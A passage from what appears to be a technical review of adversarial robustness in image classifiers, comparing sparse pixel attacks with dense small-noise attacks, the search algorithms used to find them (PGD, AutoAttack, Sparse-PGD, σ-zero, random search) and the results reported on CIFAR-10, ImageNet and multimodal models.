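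Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the effect of image size. They shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so the larger versions contained real detail instead of copied pixels. The three tasks were recognising vegetable seeds, recognising dishes of food, and identifying which image generator had made a picture. For each task and size, they trained four architectures in four ways, one without a defence and three with different defences, for a total of 192 networks. They then searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would fool each network, and recorded the average squared change per entry needed to succeed on 90 percent of correctly classified images.

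For the most robust network at each image size, the squared change needed to alter the answer fell as images grew from 64 to 400 pixels per side, by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for image generators. Forcing a particular wrong label took more distortion than causing any error, but the gap narrowed as images grew. For seeds, forcing a particular label took 3.8 times as much squared change on average at the smallest size and 2.3 times at the largest.

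An image 400 pixels on a side has 39 times as many entries as one 64 pixels on a side. If the gradient's Euclidean length does not depend on image size, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues predict for untrained networks, the squared change per entry needed to alter the answer should fall 39-fold. It fell by less for the most robust networks. Most of these had undergone adversarial training, so the result fits the finding that such training weakens the effect of image size. For undefended networks on the generator task, the fall ranged from 8-fold to about 130-fold, so no single rule describes them all.

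One of the four architectures resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it, but it also became easier to fool as the original images got larger, so the number of inputs to the network cannot explain its trend. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the images or the design of the networks.

### When only some entries may change

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues studied attacks that can change only a random selection of entries, a case between dense and sparse noise. For each image, they chose m of the d entries at random and ran a gradient attack on only those. They used networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and also tried random subspaces not aligned with individual pixels.

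The success rate depended almost entirely on one quantity:

ε · (m/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Under an ℓ∞ limit this is ε times the share of entries available, and under an ℓ2 limit it is ε times the square root of that share. An attack that can reach only a tenth of the entries therefore needs an ℓ∞ limit ten times as large, or an ℓ2 limit about 3.2 times as large, to succeed as often as one that can reach them all. In both cases, each available entry changes ten times as much. The ℓ2 relation matches the one Fawzi and colleagues had derived for random subspaces.

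A linear score gives the same formula. A random tenth of the weights has, on average, a tenth of the total absolute weight, so each entry must move ten times as far to change the score by the same amount. Godfrey and colleagues regard the close fit as support for the linear explanation. The relation holds only partly for ℓ1, because the effect there depends on the largest weight available, and a random selection may not include a large one.

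The formula also shows how much a sparse attack depends on choosing the right entries. Suppose a tester may change 24 random entries of a CIFAR-10 image and wants the same effect as a dense change of 8/255. Those are 1/128 of the image's entries, so each would have to move by about 4, which is four times the full pixel range. If a classifier behaves roughly linearly and the dense change is only just enough to fool it, any 24 entries whose changes also fool it must have unusually large weights.

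### Where the linear account fails

For a real network, the gradient gives the effect of a small change. A sparse perturbation may take a pixel from nearly black to white, and the gradient at the starting point can overestimate or underestimate the effect of such a large change.

Suppose one pixel has value 0.2 and contributes 5 · max(0, x₁ − 0.5) to a score. Its gradient is zero because a slight change leaves the contribution at zero, but moving the pixel to 1 raises the score by 2.5. Suppose a second pixel, also at 0.2, contributes 10 · min(x₂, 0.25). Its gradient is 10, which predicts a rise of 8 if the pixel moves to 1, but the contribution levels off at 0.25 and the score rises by only 0.5. A tester who ranks pixels by their gradients would choose the second pixel, even though moving the first to 1 raises the score five times as much.

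Zhong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against sparse perturbations built in a single gradient step. A stronger collection of attacks, limited to changing 20 pixels, then fooled it on every test image. A network trained against a 20-step attack still classified 36 percent of them correctly.

To find out whether the single step had chosen the wrong pixels or only changed them by the wrong amounts, the researchers scaled its perturbations down by various factors. The network's accuracy never fell below 69 percent. The successful attacks also changed very different pixels from the single step, so the researchers concluded that the single step failed mainly because it chose the wrong pixels. This network had learned to resist one-step attacks in particular, so the gradient is probably less misleading on an ordinary network.

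Even for dense noise, the evidence for the linear account is strongest when the changes to each pixel are small. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient size closely predicted vulnerability across many training methods, but the dense changes in that comparison were at most 0.5 percent of the pixel range. The usual limit of 8/255 is about six times larger.

### Sparse attacks on simple distributions

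Theorists have separately studied how well any classifier could withstand sparse noise if the data followed a simple known pattern. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, consider two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. Each entry of the input is a small signal, whose sign depends on the label, plus bell-curve noise. An attacker may set up to k entries to any value.

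Without an attacker, the best classifier for this data takes a weighted sum of the entries and checks its sign. Every classifier of this kind fails if an attacker can change even one entry (k = 1), because a single enormous value can outweigh the rest of the sum.

Their remedy is for the classifier to drop the k largest and k smallest of the products wᵢxᵢ and add up the rest. Suppose the products are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, which sum to 0.7. If an attacker changes one of the 0.2s to −100, the ordinary sum falls to −99.5. With k = 1, the classifier drops −100 and 0.3, and the remaining terms sum to 0.2, which still has the right sign.

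The attacker could choose a less extreme value so that truncation doesn't drop it, but any value that truncation keeps is no more extreme than some genuine term. Delgosha and colleagues prove that k changed entries can move the truncated sum away from the original full sum by at most 8k times the largest genuine |wᵢxᵢ|. Truncation therefore works best when many entries each contribute a little.

When every entry carries an equally strong signal, there is a threshold near √d changed entries. The truncated classifier does almost as well as if there were no attacker when far fewer entries are changed, but no classifier can do better than guessing when far more are.

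The attacker's strategy explains where √d comes from. For each entry, the attacker compares how likely its value is under the two labels, and sometimes replaces a value that favours the true label with a random one. The attacker sets the probabilities so that the entry has the same distribution under both labels, and so carries no information about the label. In the equal-signal case, each entry's signal has size 1/√d, and the attacker replaces each entry with a probability of about 0.8/√d, or about 0.8√d of the d entries on average. With 3,072 entries, the attacker can erase all information about the label by changing an average of about 44 of them.

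The defender's guarantee is much weaker at this size because it contains logarithmic factors and a large constant. For 3,072 entries, it is already worse than guessing at k = 1. The theorem describes how robustness grows with dimension, but does not give the number of changed pixels that a CIFAR-10 classifier should withstand.

Discarding informative entries can also help. In one of the paper's examples, the first entry has a signal of d^(−1/3), and all the others have weaker signals proportional to d^(−1/2). A truncated classifier can neutralise attacks on up to roughly d^(1/3) entries if it keeps the first entry, and up to roughly d^(1/2) if it ignores it. The strong entry makes the largest genuine term bigger, so larger adversarial changes can survive truncation. For other distributions there is no sharp threshold, and the classifier has to give up accuracy on clean data to gain robustness.

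*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, by Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), extends the √d threshold from bell-curve noise to a broad family of smooth distributions. Its classifier converts each entry into a measure of how strongly it indicates one label over the other, then takes a truncated sum of those measures. The result still requires the noise to be independent across entries, which is not the case for neighbouring pixels in a photograph.

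Beliaev and colleagues tested truncation in an MNIST network by having each first-layer unit drop its ten largest and ten smallest products before summing. They trained this network and an ordinary one on adversarial examples, and let the attack use 100 times the normal pixel range. The ordinary network misclassified every image once the attack could change one pixel. The truncated network kept 93 percent accuracy against three changed pixels and 59 percent against eight, and was no less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images.

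On MNIST, truncation helped less when pixels had to stay between black and white. It raised the median number of changed pixels needed to fool the network from 13 to 21, compared with from 1 to 17 when pixels could go outside that range. On CIFAR-10, with pixels kept within the normal range, truncation before the first layer of a convolutional network raised the median from 3 to 17.

The accuracy figures also depend on how long the attack searched. The truncated MNIST network's accuracy against an attack that changed eight pixels was 86 percent when the attack could try 300 candidate images and 59 percent when it could try 5,000. A longer search would probably have lowered the accuracy further.

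## How failures are searched for under each kind of noise

A gradient search looks for failures by increasing a single number, usually the loss, which training reduces. The loss is low when the classifier strongly favours the correct class and high when it favours another. The tester keeps the classifier fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. This search is much easier within the box that an ℓ∞ budget allows than within the union of flat pieces that an ℓ0 budget allows.

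### Stepping and clipping inside the box

The one-step sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by the full budget ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. This is the best possible change when the score is linear, but a network's gradient can change as the image changes.

Suppose the correct class leads by 3, and raising a certain pixel by one level out of 255 cuts the lead by 1. After four levels the lead is −1, so the classifier fails, but each further level adds 1 to the lead. With a budget of eight levels, a single step of the full budget brings the lead back to 3 and misses the failure at four levels.

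Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, write its update for a general perturbation set. For the ℓ∞ box it becomes

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ)))

where L is the loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. The loop runs as follows.

1. Start from a random δ inside the box.
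2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Move every entry by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Clip every entry of δ to between −ε and ε, and every pixel value to between 0 and 1.
5. Stop if the classifier's answer is wrong. Otherwise return to step 2.

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, an upward step takes an entry from 7/255 to 9/255. Clipping then returns it to 8/255, which doesn't affect the other entries in the image. In the example above, a search that moves two levels at a time finds the failure on its second step.

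PGD still leaves the tester to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a poor choice weakens the search. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which removes these choices and keeps its settings fixed across datasets, classifiers and norms. AutoAttack combines four attacks, two of which are versions of APGD, an automatic PGD that checks its progress at intervals. When progress has stalled, APGD halves its step size and restarts from the best perturbation so far.

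One version of APGD raises cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Its gradient can nearly vanish when a classifier is extremely confident, so the other version uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third member, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes square blocks of the image at random and keeps the changes that help cause a misclassification.

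### Why a weak search overstates robustness

When the search misses a perturbation that would fool the classifier, the image looks robust. Reported failures are easy to check, so robust images aren't mistakenly counted as failures. The measured robust accuracy (100 percent minus the robust error) can therefore be too high but not too low.

Searches can miss adversarial perturbations because of weak settings or because of gradient masking, where the perturbations exist but the gradient does not point towards them. Under gradient masking, every gradient search may fail on the same images, so running five of them may reveal little more than running one. This is partly why AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as a failure if any of its attacks breaks it. Combining attacks therefore helps even when none of them is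 weak, since two attacks can break the same number of images but not the same ones.

### Choosing pixels and choosing their values

A sparse search involves choosing which pixels to change and what colour to give each one. The two choices are linked because the most useful pixel to turn red may be useless if turned blue. A pixel's usefulness can also depend on which other pixels have changed. Trying every combination is impossible because there are about 10²³ ways to choose just ten pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

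The earliest sparse attacks chose greedily which entries to change. In their saliency map attack of 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues computed how each class score responds to each entry. They looked for entries that raise the score of a chosen wrong class and lower the others, pushed those entries to their limit, and repeated the calculation on the new image. The attack uses the gradient to solve both problems, but it predicts the effect of a large change from an estimate meant for small ones, and it does not undo bad choices.

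The one-pixel attack by Jiawei Su, Danilo Vasconcellos Vargas and Kouichi Sakurai searches without gradients. Each candidate is five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour, and differential evolution improves a population of candidates, changing position and colour together. This method makes a new candidate by adding the scaled difference between two members of the population to another member, then keeps the candidates that most harm the classification. The search uses only the classifier's output probabilities, but it has to query the classifier thousands of times for each image. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) also uses evolutionary search, for both the ℓ0 and the ℓ∞ limits.

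SparseFool, which Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard published in 2019, relies on the observation that the decision boundary is nearly flat close to most images. It finds a nearby point on the boundary with an ℓ2 search and treats the boundary there as flat. It then changes the entry with the largest weight as far as the pixel range allows, then the next largest, until the image crosses. If the real boundary curves away, SparseFool estimates it again from the new position. SparseFool does not keep to a fixed number of pixels, which is a weakness in a test. Zhong and Liu report that its success drops drastically if the tester trims its perturbations to fit a fixed limit.

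Croce and Hein presented two attacks in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019). CornerSearch tries extreme colours on one pixel at a time, ranks the results, and tests combinations drawn mostly from the top of the ranking. PGD₀ runs the PGD loop, but its projection keeps only the k pixels with the largest changes and resets the rest. A reset pixel can enter the set only if its change in a single step exceeds the accumulated change of a pixel already there, so the search easily gets stuck with its early choices. Since full-range changes are easy to see, they also made versions of the attacks that limit each pixel's change according to how much its neighbours vary, so the changes fall in textured areas, where people notice them less.

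Sparse-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues, is simpler than most of these methods and has outlasted them. It starts by setting k random pixels to random extreme colours. At each step it swaps some of them for new pixels, also in random extreme colours, and keeps the new set only if the loss improves. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on, from as many as 80 percent of the k pixels down to one or two.

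### Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu write the perturbation δ as the position-by-position product of two arrays, δ = p ⊙ m. The array p holds a candidate change for every pixel. The mask m holds a 1 for each pixel the attack currently changes and a 0 for the rest.

The only limit on the values in p is the pixel range, so Sparse-PGD updates them with the ordinary sign step followed by clipping. The mask is harder to update, because a 0 cannot move gradually towards a 1. Sparse-PGD therefore gives every pixel a continuous score and sets the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores. With k = 2 and scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the mask selects the first two pixels. If the next step changes the scores to 1.1, 0.85 and 0.95, the third pixel replaces the second.

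Each iteration computes the loss and its gradient at x + p ⊙ m, takes a sign step on p, and moves the scores along their own gradient. The gradient for a pixel's score is roughly the loss gradient at that pixel multiplied by its candidate change, so the score rises when applying that change looks likely to raise the loss. Small changes in the scores often leave their ranking, and therefore the mask, unchanged. If the mask stays the same for three iterations, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores and keeps the current p.

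The step on p has two versions. The projected version updates only the k pixels that are switched on, so the others keep candidate values that may be poor. The unprojected version updates every pixel, weighted by its score. This adjusts pixels' candidate values before the mask selects them, but each step fits the current image less closely. Neither version is better on every classifier.

Zhong and Liu tested the attacks on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, allowing changes to at most 20 pixels per image and up to 10,000 iterations. The table gives the percentage of images that six of their classifiers still labelled correctly. The Sparse-PGD column gives the result for whichever version of that attack was stronger against each classifier. The last column counts an image as correctly labelled only if both versions and Sparse-RS failed to change that.

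| Classifier | No attack | SparseFool | PGD₀ | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 17.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on ℓ∞ noise | 84.6 | 54.5 | 21.4 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Trained on ℓ2 noise | 89.8 | 55.0 | 17.2 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Trained on ℓ1 noise | 80.7 | 65.4 | 39.8 | 25.0 | 17.9 | 16.9 |
| Trained on PGD₀ noise | 90.0 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 4.9 | 27.3 | 4.5 |
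| Trained on Sparse-PGD noise | 89.8 | 88.3 | 86.1 | 61.8 | 81.7 | 61.7 |

A weak search can greatly overstate a classifier's robustness. In the fifth row, testing with PGD₀ alone gives a robust accuracy of 61.1 percent, but the true figure is at most 4.5 percent. The classifier had learned to resist the perturbations that PGD₀ finds, but other sparse perturbations still fooled it.

Sparse-PGD's advantage is clearest when the search must be short or the image is large. Below about 1,000 iterations, it beat Sparse-RS by a wide margin on every classifier except the one in the last row. On traffic signs enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, with at most 600 pixels changed, it cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 0.3 percent, while Sparse-RS cut it to 18 percent. Sparse-PGD was also faster on the classifier in the last row. Each version took 42 to 45 minutes to attack 1,000 images on one V100 graphics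 card, compared with 59 minutes for Sparse-RS, 604 for CornerSearch and 750 for PGD₀.

### σ-zero

Sparse-PGD works within a budget that the tester sets beforehand. *σ-zero*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, instead looks for the fewest changed entries that will fool the classifier on each image. The ℓ0 count has no useful gradient, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as an entry changes at all. σ-zero replaces it with a smooth function:

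Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

An unchanged entry adds nothing to this sum. A change of 0.01 adds 0.09, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91 and a change of 0.5 adds 0.996, so the sum is close to the number of changed entries when every change is either large or zero. The attack divides this approximate count by the number of entries in the image, adds a term for the correct class's lead, and minimises the total. This term falls to zero as soon as the classifier's answer is wrong.

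Each of the usual 1,000 iterations has the same steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the whole objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Step against the gradient with step size η, which starts at 1 and shrinks over the run, and clip the image to the pixel range.
3. Reset to zero every change smaller than a threshold τ, which starts at 0.3.
4. If the classifier is now wrong, raise τ slightly to force a sparser perturbation. If it is still right, lower τ to let more entries take part.
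5. Save the perturbation if it fools the classifier with fewer changed entries than any before it.

While the classifier is right, the lead term drives the search towards a mistake. Once the classifier is wrong, only the approximate count remains, and the search starts removing changes. The count's slope is about 500 times steeper at a change of 0.05 than at a change of 0.5, so small changes shrink first and large ones hardly move.

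The smooth count alone does not give sparse noise. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 entries. Without the threshold in steps 3 and 4, it changed a median of 3,070, most of them very slightly. With the threshold but without the division in step 1, the median was 65. Adjusting τ rather than fixing it made little difference with the division, but without the division, a fixed τ raised the median to 505.

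Tests covered 18 classifiers, using the full test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 ImageNet images. For the four most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, the median number of changed entries ranged from 11 to 32. For four ImageNet classifiers, it ranged from 3 to 23, out of 150,528 entries in each image. These medians count images that a classifier gets wrong unaltered as needing zero changes. The ImageNet classifier with the median of 3 mislabels about 37 percent of unaltered images, so its median understates how many changes are needed to fool it on images it classifies correctly.

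Among the competing attacks, one by Brendel and colleagues came closest to σ-zero in perturbation size. It starts from an image that is already misclassified and moves back towards the original. On the most robust of the four CIFAR-10 classifiers, it needed to change a median of 34 entries, compared with 32 for σ-zero, but it took 5.3 seconds per image, compared with 0.43. On ImageNet it took about 180 to 230 seconds per image, while σ-zero took 1 to 6.

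With a fixed budget, σ-zero can stop once it finds a perturbation within it. The next table gives robust error, in percent, for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on ℓ1 noise. Each budget is the number of entries an attack may change. The gradient attacks ran for 1,000 iterations, and Sparse-RS had 2,000 queries because it needs no backward passes.

| Attack | 24 entries | 50 entries | 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
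| PGD₀ | 23.0 | 36.2 | 67.5 |
| Sparse-RS | 30.9 | 45.7 | 63.3 |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 36.2 | 70.1 | 98.1 |
| σ-zero | 38.7 | 73.0 | 98.5 |

Across the classifiers and budgets in the paper's main text, σ-zero matched or beat every other attack in 22 of 26 comparisons of this kind. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports much weaker results for σ-zero. With a budget of 20 pixels and 10,000 iterations, it left 19 to 37 percent of images unbroken on nine publicly listed robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, while Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS together left only 5 to 14 percent. The two results are compatible because the second budget counts pixels, while σ-zero minimises the number of changed entries, which may each lie in a different pixel. Run length also matters, since random search improves a great deal between 2,000 and 10,000 queries.

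### What an ensemble adds for sparse noise

Zhong and Liu combined the two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. It runs the unprojected version first, then the projected one, then Sparse-RS's random search. Each runs for up to 10,000 iterations, and only on images for which the earlier attacks failed.

The random search guards against gradient masking. On the classifier trained on Sparse-PGD noise, it accounts for almost all of the drop from 81.7 to 61.7 percent. On classifiers trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 noise, the gradient searches find most of the failures. On other classifiers, the searches complement one another more evenly. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested the three searches on 2,000 images and a classifier trained on ℓ∞ noise. They left 10.0, 14.6 and 9.2 percent of images unbroken when run separately, and 7.6 percent together.

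To explain why one search is not enough, the same paper describes every sparse attack as a way of proposing new perturbations plus a rule for accepting them. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to propose perturbations and accepts all of them, even those that make the attack worse, while Sparse-RS proposes them at random and accepts only improvements. A simplified calculation shows how much the acceptance rule matters. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful to the attack, which may change 20 pixels and needs 10 of them to be helpful. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts everything has at most about one chance in 70 million of success at each step, while one that accepts only improvements needs about 300 steps to succeed.

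To test how reliable the gradient is, the researchers paused searches on 17 classifiers and compared the predicted effect of changing single pixels with the real effect. The gradient predicted the size of the effect poorly. The correlation between predicted and actual effect was only 0.10 to 0.28 on the nine robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, and −0.21 to 0.04 on ImageNet. On two robust ImageNet classifiers, the gradient predicted that changing any of the most promising 0.1% of pixels would cut the correct class's lead by 0.07 to 0.08, but these changes raised it by 0.02 to 0.05 on average.

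The gradient was more useful for choosing colours. It identified the best of the eight extreme colours for a new pixel 26 to 36 percent of the time on the nine CIFAR-10 classifiers, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. On robust ImageNet classifiers, it also predicted fairly well which changed pixels could be dropped from the attack, with a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65.

The resulting attack, GRS, is a random search that uses the gradient to propose changes. It favours promising new pixels but doesn't always choose the top ones, sets each to an extreme colour based on the gradient, and drops the changed pixels that seem to contribute least. It keeps a swap only if the actual loss improves. Accepting every swap instead raised the share of images that withstood the attack by 9 to 29 percentage points.

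GRS came within one percentage point of the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble or beat it on 17 of 18 main tests, and was significantly stronger on eight. It uses the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, while the ensemble uses up to 70,000. Across the CIFAR-10 tests, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed, so neither search found all the failures. For the classifier trained on Sparse-PGD noise, the ensemble reduced robust accuracy on the researchers' images to 61.3 percent and GRS reduced it to 58.0 percent. A longer run of an earlier version of GRS lowered it to 55.3 percent, and the next method may well lower these figures again.

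### Patches, rows and frames

Scattered pixel changes resemble the faults of a damaged sensor or screen, while a sticker on a road sign changes pixels that are next to each other. Such a patch is still sparse, but the tester chooses one position for the whole shape. A 5-by-5 patch fits into a CIFAR-10 image in only 784 places, so a search could try them all, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the patch's 75 colour values. A frame is a strip along the edge of the picture, so its position is fixed. Croce and colleagues extended Sparse-RS to patches and frames. They also used it to make universal patches, each a single pattern that pushes many images towards the same wrong label.

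Zhong and Liu adapted Sparse-PGD by scoring positions instead of pixels. The attack picks the best positions and places a fixed shape at each, such as a row, a square, a star or a letter. Restricting the attack to a shape gave an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier almost no protection. Accuracy fell to 1.0 percent when the attack could change one row of 32 pixels, and to 1.7 percent with a single 5-by-5 patch. Random search only reduced accuracy to 22.5 and 7.5 percent, so relying on it would have overstated robustness here too.

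Contiguous noise can do more damage than scattered noise. The classifier trained on scattered Sparse-PGD noise kept 61.7 percent accuracy against 20 scattered pixels, 46.7 percent against two 3-by-3 patches, which cover at most 18 pixels, and 26.7 percent against one 5-by-5 patch. A budget of 20 scattered pixels also allows any arrangement of 18 pixels, including the two patches. The true accuracy under that budget therefore cannot be higher than 46.7 percent, and the search among scattered pixels must have missed many failures.

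Zhong and Liu also limited how much each pixel inside a shape could change, which gives noise between the sparse and dense kinds. In 224-by-224 photographs, a letter "A" covering 1,747 pixels, each changed by at most 8/255, reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 2.0 percent. A 208-pixel circle reduced it to 44.2 percent at the same limit and to 8.8 percent when each pixel could change by up to 64/255.

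*Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024) compares changing scattered pixels with changing rows, columns, square patches and two kinds of diagonal. Four of the six models tested (ALIGN, AltCLIP, CLIP and GroupViT) are multimodal. They learn from pictures paired with text, and classify a picture by finding the caption that fits it best, such as "a photo of" followed by a class name. The other two, ResNet-50 and VAN, are ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

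For each model, the team took 100 ImageNet pictures that the model classified correctly, scaled them to its input size, and changed 4, 9 or 16 pixels. They searched for these changes with differential evolution, using a population of 300 for 100 rounds, or about 30,000 queries per picture. They ran one set of attacks to produce a particular wrong label and another to produce any wrong label.

Scattered pixels worked best against CLIP, GroupViT and both ordinary classifiers. In attacks on CLIP that aimed for a particular label, the success rate for scattered pixels rose from 50 percent with 4 pixels to 68 percent with 16, while the rate for patches rose from 33 to 50 percent. Against AltCLIP, scattered pixels worked better with 4 and 9 pixels, and patches worked slightly better with 16. Patches did best against ALIGN, where a 4-by-4 patch covering less than 0.02 percent of the picture caused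 some error in 99 percent of cases.

Botocan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how each model processes an image. CLIP, AltCLIP and GroupViT use transformers, which divide the image into tiles, so scattered pixels can disturb many tiles at once. ALIGN uses a convolutional network with 3-by-3 filters, and the success of patches rose most steeply between 2-by-2 and 3-by-3. This explanation fits their results for ALIGN, but ResNet-50 is also a convolutional network with 3-by-3 filters, and it was more vulnerable to scattered pixels. Because the study included only one convolutional multimodal model, its results can't establish whether the filters, the training data or something else makes ALIGN weak against patches.

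The comparison also favours patches slightly, because they are easier to search for. Describing 16 scattered pixels takes 80 numbers, but describing a patch of 16 takes only 50. Where scattered pixels were more effective, they were so despite the harder search. Easier searching does not seem to explain ALIGN's weakness to patches, since patches with random positions and colours, without any evolution, already fooled it in 85 percent of cases.

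### Comparing classifiers across norms and budgets

RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack at one ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget per list. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single budget with a curve of robust accuracy against budget for each of the four measures. It uses attacks like σ-zero that return the smallest successful perturbation they can find, so a single run gives the robust accuracy at every budget. For example, if three images need 3, 10 and 40 changed entries, two survive a budget of 9 and one survives a budget of 10.

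No attack finds the smallest perturbation for every image, so the team combined several. They started with a pool of attacks for each norm, including runs from different random starts and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. A greedy procedure then added computing time wherever it lowered the curves most per extra query. Each forward or backward pass counted as one query. They built the combinations using 17 classifiers and tested them on 13 others.

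At RobustBench's standard budgets, with 12,000 queries per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 unseen classifiers under ℓ2. Under ℓ1, with the budgets the team chose as standard, they did so on 10. Under ℓ∞ they did so on only 5, but trailed by 0.2 percentage points on average. For dense noise, then, two quite different sets of searches give almost the same results, which is good evidence that neither misses many failures that a gradient search could find.

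The curves also show that classifiers can rank differently at different budgets. Across a range of ℓ2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's own ranking. Changing the norm can also change the ranking. The classifier that came first over the whole ℓ∞ curve came 13th under ℓ0.

The ℓ0 results are less certain than the ℓ∞ ones. Scionis and colleagues had no AutoAttack figures to compare them with, and σ-zero accounted for about 8,500 of the 12,000 queries in their ℓ0 combination. They measured how close each combination came to the best results of the whole pool of attacks, and the ℓ0 combination scored at least 98 percent on every unseen classifier. However, the pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and they warn that it does not faithfully test defences that hide or distort the gradient.

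Their top-ranked CIFAR-10 classifier under ℓ0 was trained on Sparse-PGD noise, and its gradients are known to be misleading. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that when 20 pixels could be changed, σ-zero left 85.8 percent of images correct on this classifier and Sparse-RS left 61.4 percent. Part of that gap comes from counting pixels instead of entries, but Sparse-PGD, which works with whole pixels, also left more than 80 percent correct. The ℓ0 ranking therefore probably overstates this classifier's lead, and only a search that does not depend on the gradient could show by how much.

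## What running both tests on the same classifier shows

In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, a 2019 preprint published in PLOS ONE in 2022, Shashank Kotyan and Danilo Vasconcellos Vargas argued for testing classifiers with both sparse and dense noise. They wanted to use as few tests as possible, but thought they needed one for each extreme because a defence against one kind of noise may do nothing against the other.

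### Two searches and four levels

Kotyan and Vargas wanted a test that would work on any classifier, including one without gradients, so both their attacks use only the classifier's output probabilities. The few-pixel attack extends the one-pixel attack to several pixels. With ten pixels, it searches over the 50 numbers that set their positions and colours. The threshold attack searches over all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image and can change each by a few of the 255 brightness steps.

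Both attacks have levels 1, 3, 5 and 10. At level 3, the few-pixel attack can give three pixels any colour, and the threshold attack can move every entry by up to 3/255. A network counts as safe at a level if the attack finds no failures. None of the networks in the study was safe from either attack, even at level 1.

Kotyan and Vargas tried two search methods, differential evolution, which the original one-pixel attack uses, and CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and gradually moves and reshapes that distribution towards the best ones. At level 10, the threshold attack fooled one network on 23 percent of images with differential evolution and on 97 percent with CMA-ES. The researchers therefore used CMA-ES for their main comparison, with about 40,000 queries per image.

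### Where the two tests disagree

The main comparison covers seven network designs and three defences, with 100 CIFAR-10 images for each. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for four of these networks. In CapsNet, units work in small groups and pass their outputs to the groups that agree with them. The last row shows the same ResNet design as the first, after adversarial training on dense noise.

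| Network | Few-pixel 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Threshold 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 12 | 52 | 73 | 85 | 33 | 71 | 76 | 83 |
| WideResNet | 11 | 55 | 75 | 94 | 15 | 97 | 98 | 100 |
| CapsNet | 21 | 37 | 49 | 57 | 13 | 34 | 72 | 97 |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 22 | 52 | 66 | 86 | 3 | 12 | 25 | 57 |

At level 10, CapsNet looks much better than the adversarially trained network under the few-pixel attack and much worse under the threshold attack. With 100 images, a rate near 57 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance can't explain these gaps of 29 and 40 points. Adversarial training cut the ResNet's failure rate under the threshold attack from 83 to 57 percent but didn't change its failure rate under the few-pixel attack.

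The few-pixel attack fooled the ordinary ResNet on 85 percent of the images and the threshold attack on 83 percent, but about 17 percent of the images fooled it under only one attack. These figures imply that about 75 percent fooled it under both attacks, nine or ten percent under the few-pixel attack alone, and seven or eight percent under the threshold attack alone. If the two results were independent, about 27 percent would have fooled it under only one. Images that the ResNet classified correctly under one attack were therefore more likely than average to be classified correctly under the other, as one would expect if some images lie further than others from every decision boundary.

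Kotyan and Vargas also tested each network on the adversarial images they had found for the others. Sparse perturbations fooled other networks less often than most dense ones did. The researchers suggest that the pixels and colours that fool a network depend more on the particular network than the small changes across the whole image that fool it. However, the perturbations came from different levels, and the researchers did not match the two kinds for size.

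### How much of the disagreement comes from weak searches

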